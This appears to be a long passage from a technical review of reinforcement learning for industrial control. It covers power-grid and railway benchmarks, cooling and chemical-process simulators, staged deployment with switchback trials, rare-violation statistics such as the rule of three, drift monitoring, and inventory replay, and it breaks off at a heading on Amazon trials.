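Some differences between simulator and plant become visible only at installation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in a digital twin of a house in Madrid with 13 heating zones. The real house had no sensors for two of the simulated measurements, so the researchers had to retrain the policy without those inputs. Measured sunlight and humidity also differed from the twin's weather file, and the twin left out the steam that spread through the house when somebody showered with the bathroom door open. The researchers adjusted the weather data and added the steam to the model.

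The policy controlled the heating in the occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It generally kept the rooms comfortable, although sunlight sometimes overheated them even with the heating valves closed. The valves were inside a metal cabinet and received commands over Wi-Fi, and a lost connection could delay a command until the next decision, 30 minutes later. Nobody tested the old controller under comparable conditions, so the trial provides no evidence of energy savings in the real house.

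A simulator that matches the plant today can become inaccurate as the plant changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes particle accelerators that drift with temperature, radiation damage and the settling of their parts while the simulator stays the same. In a factory, boilers lose efficiency, engineers add equipment, and electricity tariffs change. The Darmstadt researchers warn that each change may require recalibration and retraining, usually with another search for the algorithm's settings.

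This upkeep puts a learned policy at a disadvantage to a solver. If the warehouse turns out to hold only 98 units instead of 100, an engineer can change one number and the solver's next plan will stay within the new limit. A policy trained for 100 units will keep ordering for 100 until the engineer retrains it, unless capacity is part of its state and was varied during training, or a mask with the new limit corrects its orders.

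## Shared test environments for power grids, railways and energy systems

Most of the simulators in the previous section model one plant, which makes it hard for other researchers to check or compare the results. Some grid and railway operators have therefore helped build public simulators. The best known are Grid2Op for power grids and Flatland for railways.

### Grid2Op and the layout of a substation

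RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid, released Grid2Op as open-source software. The software simulates a grid in five-minute steps. A line that carries too much power heats up and can sag or suffer damage. Operators usually respond by redispatching, which means paying some power stations to produce more and others less.

Changing the grid's layout costs much less. In a Grid2Op substation, every line, generator and load (a town or factory that draws power) connects to one of two conductors called busbars. Moving some elements to the other busbar splits the substation into two separate points, which redirects power through the rest of the grid.

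van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, explain why solvers have trouble with this problem. Power flow is nonlinear, the busbar choices are discrete, and the number of layouts is enormous. Existing methods typically cover only a few substations, simplify the physics, or plan for a single moment.

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, give a formula for the number of new layouts at one substation:

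$$N=2^{\,n_{\text{line}}+n_{\text{gen}}+n_{\text{load}}-1}-2^{\,n_{\text{gen}}+n_{\text{load}}}-1 .$$

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has seven elements, each of which can connect to either of two busbars, giving 128 arrangements. Exchanging the two busbars changes nothing, so only 64 are different. In eight of these, all four lines are on the same busbar, so the substation either stays whole or cuts off a generator or load. Removing them leaves 56. The formula subtracts one more to give 55, but counting the valid splits directly gives 56, so the last subtraction may be a mistake. Each additional line doubles the number of different arrangements, and on the larger grids a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations.

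### The power-network competitions

In 2019 RTE launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which continued until 2023. An agent had to keep a simulated grid running for as long as possible. The run ended if the grid could not meet demand or broke into disconnected parts.

Successful entries rarely relied on learning alone. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces two practices back to the first competition. Entrants let the agent act only when the load on a line passed a threshold, and they simulated the policy's most promising actions before choosing one. The 2022 winner searched through sequences of future actions, as game-playing programs do. Several entries that used expert rules and brute-force search instead of reinforcement learning also finished in the top three.

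Each competition used different data, and entrants chose their own inputs and sets of actions, so it is hard to compare their scores.

### RL2Grid

RL2Grid standardises these choices. Marchesini and colleagues developed it with staff from the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. It has 39 tasks on seven base grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. In 32 tasks the agent changes the grid's layout, and in the other seven it adjusts the output of generators and batteries. A full run covers a month in about 8,000 steps. Some grids include planned maintenance and an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning, as a storm might.

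The layout tasks have up to five levels of difficulty, from 50 actions at the easiest to more than 73,000 at the hardest. To choose the actions for each level, the researchers ran simulations for 72 hours and ranked actions by how long the grid survived them in normal conditions.

They also wrote two rules based on operators' practice. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The recovery rule uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time. The learned policy takes over when a line passes the threshold.

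The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived with 50 actions available. The policies used the standard algorithm PPO.

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

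On the small grid, the idle rule raised another algorithm, DQN, from 7% to 86%. One likely reason is that an untrained agent forced to act every five minutes soon disrupts a healthy grid. On the three larger grids in the table, the recovery rule, which restores the layout, did better than the idle rule with all three algorithms tested, but the best result was only 29%, or a little over eight days. Idling did better only on the small grid, although Marchesini and colleagues suggest that it works better than restoring the layout.

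Adjusting generators was even harder. PPO kept the small grid running for 17% of the month and the larger ones for at most 25%. All training stopped after 48 hours on ordinary processors, so longer training might give better results.

The benchmark also has 64 constrained versions of the layout tasks. One set limits unmet demand and disconnected parts of the grid, and the other limits overloaded lines and the disconnections they cause. Marchesini and colleagues tested PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on the small grid. The constrained agents controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded their violation limits, and overloaded the lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the problem harder to optimise.

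The main text and the appendix disagree on the budgets. The main text sets the budget for unmet demand and disconnection to zero, but the appendix sets it to 50 and sets the budget for overloads to zero. A budget of 50 for unmet demand and disconnection would have no effect, because a run ends at the first case of either and its cost can never get near 50.

### Better scores on the small grid, early collapse on the large one

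Later work has almost solved the 14-substation grid. Zetto and colleagues found that doing nothing kept the grid running for 10.5% of a 28-day period. A well-tuned PPO agent with expert rules reached 91.8%, and an agent that searched ahead, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, reached 98.4%. The search agent did best with the simplest reward, which depended only on keeping the grid running. The trained agents' figures are averages of the best point in each of four training runs, so a policy chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

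Larger grids are a different matter. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each possible action. When the grid is in danger, the policy chooses among the 64 or 512 actions with the lowest predicted load. They tested it on five unseen weeks for each grid:

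- With 14 substations, it survived every week in full.
- With 36 substations, it survived 88% of the steps, compared with 69% for PPO.
- With 118 substations and an opponent, it lasted 36 hours on average, compared with 9 for PPO. A specialised program adapted from a 2023 competition winner lasted 60 hours.

The opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, but Dogoulis and Cordy limited their policy to one action per step, which partly explains the gap between their policy and the specialised program. Even the best of these controllers failed, on average, before the end of the third day.

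### Flatland and the 2020 competition

The Swiss Federal Railways handle more than 10,000 train runs a day, and one broken-down train can delay many others. With the company AIcrowd, the railway built the Flatland simulator to study how to reschedule trains after such a disruption. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules. The map is a grid of square cells, some of which contain track or switches. At each step, a train can go forward, turn left or right at a switch, stop, or carry on as before. Trains cannot reverse, so two that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the run. A train that breaks down stays in place for 20 to 50 steps.

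The German and French national railways also sponsored the 2020 competition. Teams earned between 0 and 1 on each map, scoring higher when more trains arrived and when they arrived sooner. Each team's total was the sum of its scores on as many maps as it could get through in eight hours of computing time.

| Team | Method | Total score | Trains that arrived | Maps attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
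| An_Old_Driver | Operations research | 297.5 | 98.6% | 363 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning | 214.2 | 78.5% | 336 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning | 181.5 | 88.1% | 229 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | Reinforcement learning | 127.9 | 66.4% | 230 |

The winning team used prioritised planning. The program puts the trains in order and finds the shortest route for the first. It then finds a route for each later train that avoids the cells earlier trains have reserved at each moment. To improve the plan, the program repeatedly picks a group of trains, replans their routes, and keeps the new routes if total travel time falls. After a breakdown, it replans only the trains that would have passed through the affected switches and crossings later.

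Even without these improvements, the team's planner scored 282.6, well above the best learned entry. Laurent and colleagues attribute the advantage to central planning, which can coordinate many trains at once. In the learned entries, each train largely decided for itself, and a single deadlock could spread. The best learning teams reduced this risk by limiting the number of trains on the map. JBR_HSE, for example, trained a classifier to predict whether a train would arrive, and initially let the train depart only if the predicted chance was above 92%.

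### A learned dispatcher for 80 trains

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when a train departs and another to choose its route. In Flatland, a train departs by choosing to move forward, the same action it uses along the track, and fewer than 15% of forward moves are departures. A single policy therefore gets little practice at departures, which affect all the other trains. Both policies learned by imitating a search program, using only the records of trains that reached their destinations.

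The researchers, some of whom work for the Swiss railway, tested the agent at five levels with 7, 10, 20, 50 and 80 trains, using 50 random seeds. They compared it with four baselines: a greedy rule that always takes the shortest route, the 2020 winner's planner, a rule that avoids deadlocks on fixed routes, and an earlier learned policy called TreeLSTM.

With 7 or 10 trains, every method except the greedy rule performed about equally well, and the 2020 planner delivered the most trains. In heavier traffic, the new agent performed best. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations, and at most four (5%) were deadlocked on average. The remaining 45% or so either never departed or were still travelling when time ran out. The low deadlock rate therefore depends partly on keeping trains off the track, and a railway would have to count those cancellations as service failures.

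The comparison also favours the new agent because all trains moved at the same speed, while the 2020 planner and TreeLSTM were designed for mixed speeds. Both older systems scored below their published results. Castagna and colleagues chose constant speed to make traffic denser, and it put about 64 of the 80 trains on the network at once, compared with 46 under the mixed speeds of the 2020 competition. Their results do not overturn those of 2020, because they have not yet tested mixed speeds, which they plan to do next.

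### Liquid cooling and chemical reactors

*LC-Opt* simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose cooling plant removes 8 to 28 megawatts of heat, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. Agents set the temperature and flow of the coolant, the valves that divide it among groups of servers, and the water temperature at the cooling towers.

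*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) compared learned policies with a controller based on an industry guideline. On a small version with five server cabinets, the guideline controller kept the servers between 20 and 40°C for 77% of the time. The best learned policy did so for 96% of the time and used 13% less power at the cooling towers. A learned policy that could not control the valves kept the servers in that range for 65% of the time.

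Without retraining, the best policy also kept temperatures in range more often on four larger systems, although it used 2% more tower power on one of them. The researchers wrote the guideline controller themselves, so these results do not show that the policy would outperform Frontier's own controls.

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) covers chemical processes such as a stirred reactor and a set of connected water tanks. It compares three learning algorithms with a model predictive controller that was given a perfect model and every future disturbance. No real controller could have this information, so the comparison shows how much room for improvement remains. All three algorithms came close to the controller's performance on the reactor but fell far short of it on the tanks.

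Two of the experiments show that a small change in test conditions can reverse the ranking of two algorithms, SAC and DDPG. Agents were trained on reactor feed temperatures between 330 and 370 kelvin, then tested on a sudden change in that temperature. Within the training range, SAC did better than DDPG. At 375 kelvin, 5 degrees above the range, SAC overreacted and DDPG did better.

The other experiment limited the reactor's temperature. Adding a penalty to the reward reduced the violation rate from 7.27% to 0.03%. The paper defines this rate as a share of episodes, but with 50 episodes the lowest possible rate above zero is 2%. The 0.03% figure matches one violation in 3,000 steps, since each of the 50 episodes had 60 steps. One violation in 50 episodes would matter a great deal if each episode were a production batch.

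### Controllers from language models

Language models can now write control programs or choose actions themselves, which makes them an alternative to policies trained with reinforcement learning. *ControlHarbor* (2026) is a benchmark in which a coding agent writes controllers, each in one session, to test how they compare with reinforcement learning on the same plant. The plants include networked systems and walking robots. The paper also cites earlier work on controlling fluid flow, where programs maintained by a coding agent matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on 10 of 13 benchmarks. An engineer can read such a program line by line, which is difficult with a neural network.

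For power grids, the published work combines language models with trained policies. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses both together in Grid2Op, so it does not show which would do better alone.

The closest comparison for cooling is in LC-Opt, where Naug and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the decisions of their trained policy. The best fine-tuned model kept servers cooler and used less cooling-tower power than the policy it imitated, while models that saw only a few examples in the prompt did worse. The fine-tuned models still depended on reinforcement learning for their training data. They could also explain their actions in words, but a human expert found that one explanation left out most of the settings the policy had chosen.

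### What a benchmark score predicts

Survival time is a weak measure of safety. Grid2Op disconnects a line only after more than two steps of overload, so a policy could overload a line for ten minutes, relieve it, repeat this all month, and still score 100%. Real operators make every effort to prevent overheating. They also require the grid to withstand the failure of any single component, a rule known as N-1 security. RL2Grid's opponent disconnects lines at random, so a grid can survive the month because the failure that would have made it collapse never occurred.

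Average survival also hides how often a policy fails. If the grid collapsed on the last day of every 28-day run, it would survive 96% of the steps but complete none of the runs. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) therefore reports both average survival and the share of runs completed. For one of its designs, the average covers only the three training runs out of five that succeeded, and an operator would need to know about the other two. The length of the test also matters. Malik tested a shield on 200-step runs, which cover less than 17 hours.

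The simulators also leave out limits that real operators must respect. Operators must keep voltage within a safe range, but RL2Grid's constraints cover only overloads, unmet demand and disconnected parts of the grid. Its data are synthetic, and its largest grid has 118 substations, while real grids can have thousands of connection points. In a real substation, some elements cannot connect to every busbar, so a layout that keeps the simulated grid running may be impossible to build. Flatland, the railway simulator, does not model shortages of drivers or carriages.

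RL2Grid's easiest level preselects the actions that did least harm in normal conditions, but these may not be the ones that relieve an overloaded line in a storm. A policy that scores well with 50 selected actions may also do so partly because people chose those actions well. An operator would have to repeat the selection to use the same method on another grid, and perhaps again whenever engineers add a line.

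Few of these studies include the tools that operators use now. Doing nothing is a common baseline for power grids, but a control room has experienced staff and its own simulation software. A simple search can also outperform a learned policy. On the 36-substation grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's policy was about 200 times faster than a program that simulated every action one step ahead, but it earned 5% less reward. The slower program took only 0.18 seconds per step on average, and five minutes were available, so the policy's extra speed is of little use here, as with the heat pump.

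Physical testbeds such as the ETA factory expose problems that simulators omit, but each covers one plant for a short time, and nobody would deliberately overload it as a test. Simulators can repeat a storm or a train breakdown thousands of times, so they are good for finding policies that fail.

Nobody can build a second national grid or railway for testing, so the nearest substitute would be to replay difficult days from an operator's records in the operator's own simulation software. Researchers could then compare the learned policy's decisions with those the staff made at the time.

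## Staged release and the statistics of rare violations

Replaying an operator's difficult days is usually the first of several stages between training a policy and giving it control. The policy may next run beside the existing controller without acting, then advise staff, then take control within narrow limits that are later widened. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a similar path, ending in a full release with a rollback procedure that engineers have already tested.

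### From recorded data to control

In a replay, engineers feed recorded readings to the policy and inspect the actions it proposes. This exposes proposals outside the permitted range, mixed-up units and crashes caused by missing sensors. The records don't contain the plant's response to those proposals, so engineers have to estimate it with a simulator or off-policy evaluation.

Recorded data can also show whether a model has learned what the controls do. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the live trials of BCOOLER, the offline-trained agent mentioned earlier, which ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of large buildings. Some early models predicted well but ignored the agent's actions, because the existing rules had rarely varied many of the settings. The team wrote tests based on known relationships.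 One test takes a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, changes the setting by half a degree, and compares the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. The combined score on a few dozen relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

Shadow running, as with the hotel's cooling valves, reveals late sensor readings, slow calculations and disagreements with the existing controller, but not how the plant responds to the agent. Suppose the warehouse holds 70 units, the existing rule orders 20 and the shadow agent proposes 60. If customers take 10 units, the log shows a closing stock of 80 and no overflow, although the agent's order would have brought the stock to 120. The next day, the agent starts from the stock level that the existing rule produced. A month of shadow running therefore records 30 daily decisions by the agent without showing how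 their effects would build on each other.

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use "shadow mode" for a riskier setup in which the agent trains on the live system and takes over from the existing controller in states where it is predicted to do better. They tested this only on a simulated task of reaching a goal around an obstacle. Because the term can have this meaning, a requirement for shadow running before release should specify that the agent's commands must not reach the equipment.

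When an agent only advises staff, the plant's real response can be observed only for the suggestions they accept. If staff reject the strangest suggestions, the effects of those suggestions remain unknown, and the agent may try them once it has control. Google used an advisory system for data-centre cooling from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some new practices from the system but found its recommendations took too much effort to carry out.

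Google then let the software control the cooling directly, within narrow limits that the company planned to widen later. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later, though a comparison with past performance can't separate the software's effect from other changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, describe the system's algorithm as similar to their own.

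Operating an agent within narrow limits shows how the system responds to small changes. A warehouse manager might let the agent depart from the usual order by at most 20 units. If the manager later allows 40, the agent can reach stock levels it has never visited, and the lack of violations in the first period is little evidence that it will be safe at those levels.

Giving an agent more control requires a reliable way to take that control back. In the BCOOLER trials, the existing rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant accepted the agent's commands. Control returned to the rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The engineers could also remove the agent by hand, and the operator then had to flip the switch again to restore it.

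### Comparing two controllers on one plant

Two controllers cannot run the same chillers at the same time, and if they run in different months, the weather may explain any difference in their results. A switchback experiment therefore alternates between them. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing (2022)* mentions a 1941 study that used this method, alternating the diets of individual dairy cows to measure the effect on milk yield.

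Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER and the existing rules on alternate days at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. They discarded the first two hours after each handover, sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the controllers only within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to conditions that occurred more often.

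This matching can reverse a result. Suppose power use is 500 kilowatts in hot hours and 300 in mild ones under the old rules, and 475 and 255 under the agent. If 70% of the agent's hours are hot but only 30% of the old rules' hours are, average use is 409 kilowatts under the agent and 360 under the rules. The agent appears to use 14% more power, although it uses 5% less in hot hours and 15% less in mild ones.

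BCOOLER saved 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. It had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as water temperatures. It could check the action constraints before sending a command, so it could guarantee they were met. For the measurements, ten neural networks predicted the most extreme value over the next 15 minutes, and BCOOLER rejected an action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeded the limit. For example, if the limit were 45°F, it would reject an action with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F.

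The agent considered up to 100,000 candidate actions and usually chose the permitted one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty. It explored on 5% of decisions, favouring promising actions whose effects were uncertain. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers, because a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

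Both controllers sometimes broke measurement limits that the engineers had set too tightly. The engineers also compared the two controllers' decisions and found that some constraints blocked the agent from actions the old rule-based controller took, so they relaxed those constraints.

The savings may not hold for a whole year. The trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and in the published breakdown for one site, the agent saved more in cool weather and at low load. The researchers retrained the model daily and fixed software during the trials, so the results come from a series of agents rather than one fixed policy. They also tuned the existing rules beforehand, which made them harder for BCOOLER to beat. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

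A month of testing can leave a lot of uncertainty about how much energy a controller saves. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in the same occupied house. Reinforcement learning saved 20.9% of heating energy compared with a constant temperature setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6–38.3%. Model predictive control saved 18.1%, with an interval of 4.4–30.9%. These intervals are too wide to show which method saves more. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the reinforcement learning controller.

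Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling and found that only 9% gave confidence intervals for savings. They judged that 71% of the demonstrations used methods that could give unreliable estimates. In commercial buildings, reported energy savings averaged 27% in tests that controlled part of a building and 13% in tests that controlled the whole building.

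Heat moving between rooms can explain part of that gap. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a controller that heated a quarter of a building. It cut that part's heating bill by 18%, but heat flowed in from the other rooms and raised their bill, so the whole building saved only 1.5%. BCOOLER's savings cover the whole chiller plant, but not the fans that blow air through the building. Those fans might work harder if the agent supplied warmer water.

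### Carry-over between periods

One controller can leave the system in a condition that helps or hurts the next. Suppose the warehouse agent orders nothing on its days and sells from stock, so the old rule has to refill the shelves on the following days. If the manager compares purchases day by day, the agent looks cheaper than it is, because the cost of replacing the stock it sold is counted on the old rule's days. Ignoring the first two hours of each day wouldn't correct the comparison, because the effect lasts for days.

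*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* analyses experiments that repeatedly turn an intervention on and off, in systems where the effects of each switch fade at a steady rate. With a plain comparison of the on and off periods, the error shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding the data from a suitable period after each switch reduces this to a little over four times.

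*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks (2026)* describes the remaining trade-off. Frequent switching balances weather and other outside conditions between the controllers, while longer periods give the previous controller's effects time to fade. A plant with a large heat store may need periods of several days. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments (2024)* warns that the design may be unsuitable when these carry-over effects are strong, switching is expensive or the system changes rapidly.

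Choosing the controller at random each day also keeps the choice from coinciding with another regular pattern, such as a cleaning schedule. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested this approach on two years of hourly energy data from 639 commercial buildings, with a simulated change to the cooling controls. Random switching typically needed 36 weeks, compared with 104 for the usual before-and-after method, and the median improvement in accuracy was 74%. It was also less affected by unrelated changes, such as a new occupancy pattern.

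### The rule of three

Energy savings appear every day, but a serious violation may happen once in several years. Suppose each hour has the same probability p of a violation, independently of every other hour. The probability of n hours without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

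The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

For the 2,000 clean hours in the data-centre study, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 violations an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the record is compatible with about 13 violations a year. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But a controller that averages one violation a year has an 80% chance of running for 2,000 hours without one. Lowering the bound to one violation a year would take about 26,000 clean hours, or three years.

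The usual standard error calculated from 2,000 zeros is also zero, which misleadingly suggests certainty. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints (2026)* proves that a valid safety test needs a margin even when the recorded costs don't vary, because an unsafe system can produce the same violation-free sample.

The bound also assumes that engineers fix the length of the test in advance and count every attempt. Suppose a controller causes a violation every 667 hours on average, and the team restarts the clock after each one. The controller will eventually run for 2,000 hours without a violation, after about a year and a half on average, even though it has not improved. Testing 20 equally bad versions has a similar effect, since on average one of them will pass by luck.

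Hours of plant operation are rarely independent or equally risky. If a cooling system fails on hot afternoons, one bad day may contain several violations. Counting days instead of hours gives 83 trials and an upper bound of about 13 bad days a year, but it doesn't limit the number of bad hours in each day. If the test period contained no heatwave, it provides no direct evidence about heatwaves.

### Evidence beyond clean hours

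Stress tests focus on conditions that are rare in ordinary operation. Suppose a policy completes 3,000 independently simulated heatwave days without a violation. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the chance of a violation per heatwave day. At a site with ten such days a year, that is at most one day with a violation per century on average, a far lower rate than any live trial could establish. The bound applies to the real site only if the simulator is accurate and the simulated days represent the heatwaves the site will have. *PowerZooJax (2026)*, a set of simulated power-system tasks, reports stress-test results separately but notes that a strong score does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

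Formal checks don't depend on sampling, so with the warehouse mask in place, engineers don't need to wait three years to estimate the overflow rate. They can focus the live trial on testing the mask's assumptions, for example that the stock count is accurate and that deliveries match the orders.

Near misses provide information about risk before a violation occurs. Suppose two cooling policies both stay below 25°C for 2,000 hours, but one never exceeds 23°C and the other spends 40 hours above 24.8°C. The rule of three gives both the same bound on the violation rate, although the second has much less room for error. Engineers can fit a statistical curve to the highest temperatures and estimate how often the temperature would exceed 25°C, but the estimate depends on the curve's shape beyond the data. Near misses also give little warning of sudden failures, such as a pump that trips without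 first slowing down.

### Drift, rollback and retraining

A policy that passed every test can become unsafe as the plant changes. In the BCOOLER trials, mineral deposits and dirt gradually reduced the chillers' efficiency, which jumped back up after cleaning. Temperature sensors also drifted. Sometimes a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main water pipe, and the agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get water at the 45°F limit. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2°F above the limit until the agent adjusted.

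Engineers can monitor drift by comparing predictions with measurements. Let e be the day's average temperature minus the predicted one. A simple running score is

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+e_t-k),$$

where k is the error that engineers are willing to ignore. Suppose k is 0.1°C and fouling makes the water 0.3°C warmer than predicted every day. The score rises by 0.2 a day and reaches an alarm level of 1 after five days. An alarm set to sound only when a single day's error exceeded 0.5°C would stay silent. A second score with the sign of e reversed catches drift in the other direction.

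A broken limit, a lost connection or the lack of any permitted action calls for an immediate return to the fallback controller. A slow rise in the drift score may justify only narrower limits and an inspection. Reinstalling last month's policy, a common remedy for faulty software, may not help if the plant itself has changed. The existing controller is usually a better first choice, unless it relies on the same faulty sensor. Operators can keep running the existing controller on a small share of randomly chosen days after the trial ends. The equipment is probably at fault if energy use rises under both controllers, and the policy if it rises only under the agent.

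Retraining creates a new policy, so the old policy's hours without a violation no longer count directly as evidence of safety. BCOOLER retrained every day, while a test of 2,000 hours takes 12 weeks, so no version could have completed one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes a slower cycle, in which researchers analyse the data between deployments and then release a redesigned system. Before each release, engineers can repeat the replays, model tests and stress tests within days, run the new version in shadow, and start it again within narrow limits. Approval is easier to renew if a fixed mask or shield enforces the most serious limits, because its guarantee holds for any policy. If the plant has changed, engineers have to check the shield's model again.

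### Deployment in power systems

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* concludes that reinforcement learning has so far been deployed in pilots and in low-risk, small-scale systems. The review does not distinguish safe reinforcement learning from other kinds. Its examples come mostly from buildings and individual power stations. They include software that tunes four gas turbines in Dubai and a cooling system for small Canadian data centres, which used nearly 12% less electricity a year in pilot tests.

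DeepThermal is the example closest to the methods in this field. It learned from one to two years of records to adjust combustion in coal-fired power stations, using a Lagrangian method to handle constraints, and operators deployed it in four large plants in China. In live experiments at three load levels, the maximum gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31% to 0.52% and took about an hour to reach. Each experiment lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours, so by the rule of three they provide almost no evidence about rare violations.

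Controlling a transmission grid is harder because the effects of a mistake can spread to other equipment and some emergencies require a response within 100–300 milliseconds. The review recommends starting with microgrids, buildings and schemes that shift electricity demand, then moving to regional grids, and only later to critical tasks such as keeping the grid's frequency stable.

Malik wrote in April 2026 that deployment in real power systems remained limited. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis (2026)* gives safety constraints, the amount of data needed and rare but critical failures as reasons practical use remains difficult. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, even the researchers who ran a learned policy on the Darmstadt heating network expect further technical, organisational and economic obstacles in ordinary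 factories.

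## Inventory and dispatch in commercial use

Power companies have mostly kept reinforcement learning in pilots and small systems, but logistics companies use it on a larger scale. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lyft, a US ride-hailing company, began using reinforcement learning in all its regions in 2021 to match drivers with riders. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one learned policy has restocked every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its Chinese shopping site, since October 2025.

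Mistakes in inventory and dispatch usually do little harm. A bad order leaves surplus stock or an empty shelf, and a bad match makes somebody wait, but neither destroys equipment. Decisions are also small and frequent. Alibaba's policy orders separately for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse, typically every four or seven days, so the next order can often make up for a bad one. A retailer can also test a new policy on half its products while the old one controls the rest, which isn't possible with a single cooling plant. Products run out often enough for such a trial to measure the difference, so the rule of three is less of an obstacle here. The main exception is a fault that affects every product at once, which can happen when one policy controls them all.

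### Replaying recorded demand

Suppose a warehouse's records show demand of 30, 40 and 20 units on three days. To test a new ordering rule, a program starts with the first morning's stock, subtracts 30, adds what the new rule would have ordered, and moves on to the next day. It can score even an untried rule this way, because customers don't know what the manager ordered and so would have wanted the same amounts under any rule.

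Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, used this idea to turn Amazon's records into a simulator. They also proved a limit on the error. Let J be a policy's true average reward per product over T weeks, and Ĵ its score on the records of N products. With probability 1 − δ, every one of M candidate policies satisfies

$$|\hat J-J|\ \le\ T\,R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}},$$

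where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible weekly rewards. The bound grows in proportion to the number of weeks, whereas the weights in ordinary off-policy evaluation grow exponentially with the number of decisions. With 80,000 products, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 1% of the largest possible difference in total reward. The proof assumes that products are independent, but a recession changes demand for thousands of them together, so the real error could be larger.

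Replay also needs a record of demand, but shops record only sales. If 40 customers want a product and only 25 units are left, the shop records 25 sales. Madeka and colleagues estimated the missing demand from visits to products' web pages. If 1,000 visits while a product was in stock led to 50 sales, another 400 visits while it was out of stock would count as 20 missed sales. This assumes that the second group of visitors would have bought at the same rate as the first.

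The harder problem is that an order can change later demand. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) points out that customers who find a product sold out may buy a substitute, come back later or give up, and that this behaviour is hard to model. If a rule lets one brand of coffee run out, sales of another may rise, but a replay that treats the brands separately would not capture this. A very large order might also change the supplier's price or delivery time.

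### Randomised trials at Amazon

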